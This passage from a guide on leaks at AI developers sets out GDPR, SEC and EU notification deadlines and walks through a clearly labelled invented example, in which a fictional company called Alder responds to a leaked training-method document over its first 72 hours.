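The GDPR applies to far more leaks than the AI rules do, since a leaked list of customers or contractors is enough to trigger it. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, lets a company send information in phases and requires it to explain any delay beyond 72 hours. A supplier that handles data on a client's behalf must tell the client "without undue delay", so a breach at a company like Mercor can trigger several notification deadlines at once.

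This deadline may get longer. The European Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*. National governments also backed 96 hours in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). But plans should keep using 72 hours, because negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

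Under the SEC's 2023 securities rule, a company's duty to disclose an incident begins when it judges the incident to be material. The company has some time to investigate first, but it may not delay that judgement unreasonably. Privately held developers have no such duty to the SEC.

Many damaging leaks trigger none of these rules. Anthropic's publication of Claude Code's source involved no weights and, by the company's account, no customer data. A leaked system prompt, a chief executive's memo or a description of a new training method would usually be exempt too, unless it contained personal data or belonged to a listed company that judged the leak to be material. Contracts with customers or suppliers may still require notice, so a plan needs to list those deadlines too.

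Companies can also share information voluntarily. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook on how AI companies and their partners can tell each other and the government about security incidents and vulnerabilities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Both the playbook and the agreement are more useful after an attack, when other companies may be the next target, than after an employee's careless upload.

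### An invented example: the first 72 hours

Alder is an imaginary AI developer in California with 1,500 employees, an office in Berlin and no listed shares. It has signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, an outside researcher emails Alder's security address to say that an anonymous account has posted a 14-page Alder document on a public website. The document describes a new training method. The researcher has also spotted an access token on page 9.

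The engineer on duty finds the original document in Alder's files and calls the head of security, who leads the response. Alder's plan lets her, or a deputy if she can't be reached, revoke any credential, close any internal system for up to four hours and approve takedown notices for specific addresses. Only the chief executive can approve a longer shutdown or a public accusation. By 9:20 the engineer has disabled the token, which gave access to a dashboard of test results. He saves the dashboard's logs and a dated copy of the public page.

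A colleague opens the link to confirm what is there, and at 9:45 a lawyer sends the website a takedown notice for that one address. The notice relies on Alder's copyright, which covers the document's text but not the method.

Meanwhile, two employees separately read all 14 pages and list everything that could hurt somebody. Both notice a customer's name and the test scores of an unreleased model. Only one notices that an appendix gives the names and pay of 40 contractors, 12 of whom work for the Berlin office. If each reader misses a detail like this one time in five, both will miss it only one time in 25, provided they work separately. Because of the appendix, the GDPR applies. Alder's lawyer could argue that the reporting period started when the second reader found the names, but she counts from 9 a.m. to be safe, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Friday.

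Around noon, Alder phones the customer and writes to the 40 contractors, telling them what the document reveals about them. At 1 p.m. it publishes a short statement:

> One of our research documents is online. We did not intend to publish it. We have disabled an access token it contained and contacted the people we know are affected. We are still checking what else may be exposed and will post an update by 6 p.m. tomorrow.

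The statement doesn't call the document old or harmless, or blame a hacker or an employee, because Alder hasn't established any of this. Employees get the same text ten minutes earlier, along with where to send information and a request not to download or share the document. Their version also reminds them that they may still take safety concerns to a regulator, in case anyone reads the message as an order to keep quiet about everything.

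By Wednesday morning the first estimate looks too small. The dashboard's logs show that somebody used the token on Monday night, before anyone at Alder knew about the leak, and downloaded results from three other projects. One of the downloaded files contains another key, which the engineer disables. Alder publishes an update with these findings at 11 a.m., seven hours earlier than promised.

The number of copies is also rising. Alder's staff found six on Tuesday at noon. They have had 14 removed since then, but 31 are online on Wednesday morning, including one on a file-sharing network with no host to ask. Under the plan, they stop general removals when the total has grown between two counts despite removals and at least one copy is out of reach. Both conditions are met, so the head of security ends the general search after 24 hours. Her staff keep asking hosts to remove copies that include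 the contractors' pay, because each removal makes it a little less likely that a fraudster or a future employer will find that information. They also pursue anyone who tries to sell the document.

If the stopping rule is wrong and the spread was about to slow by itself, Alder will leave up some copies that it could have removed. That would do it little harm, since its main rivals have probably read the document by now. If the rule made Alder stop too late, its lawyers would be busy with notices while the contractors waited for answers.

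The head of research takes over much of the remaining work. She assumes that competitors know the method and asks how that would change Alder's plans. She decides to continue the project and publish a paper about it earlier, so that Alder at least gets the credit. A patent lawyer also starts work, because US law generally gives an inventor a year to apply after a disclosure like this. The safety team checks whether the document would help anyone get round the safeguards of Alder's current models. If it would, changing those safeguards becomes the most urgent task.

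A lawyer and a senior manager from another department look for the source. They find that 180 employees had access to the document and 22 opened it in the past month. Somebody may have sent it to an outside colleague for comments, so they also ask what sharing the project's managers had allowed. When one employee says he emailed the file to a friend, Alder suspends his access to the project. It doesn't dismiss him, because the friend may not have posted the file and a manager may have approved the email.

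On Thursday at 4 p.m., 55 hours after the first message, the lawyer sends a report to Berlin's data-protection authority. In it, the lawyer gives the number of contractors, describes what Alder has done and says the company does not know how many people have downloaded the appendix. Alder has nothing to report under SB 53 or the EU code, because no weights left its systems and nobody was hurt. If Alder had found in Wednesday's logs that the intruder had also used the token to copy model weights, it would have had until the following Monday to tell the AI Office. If its shares were listed and its directors had judged the leak material on Thursday, it would have had to file with the SEC by the next Wednesday.
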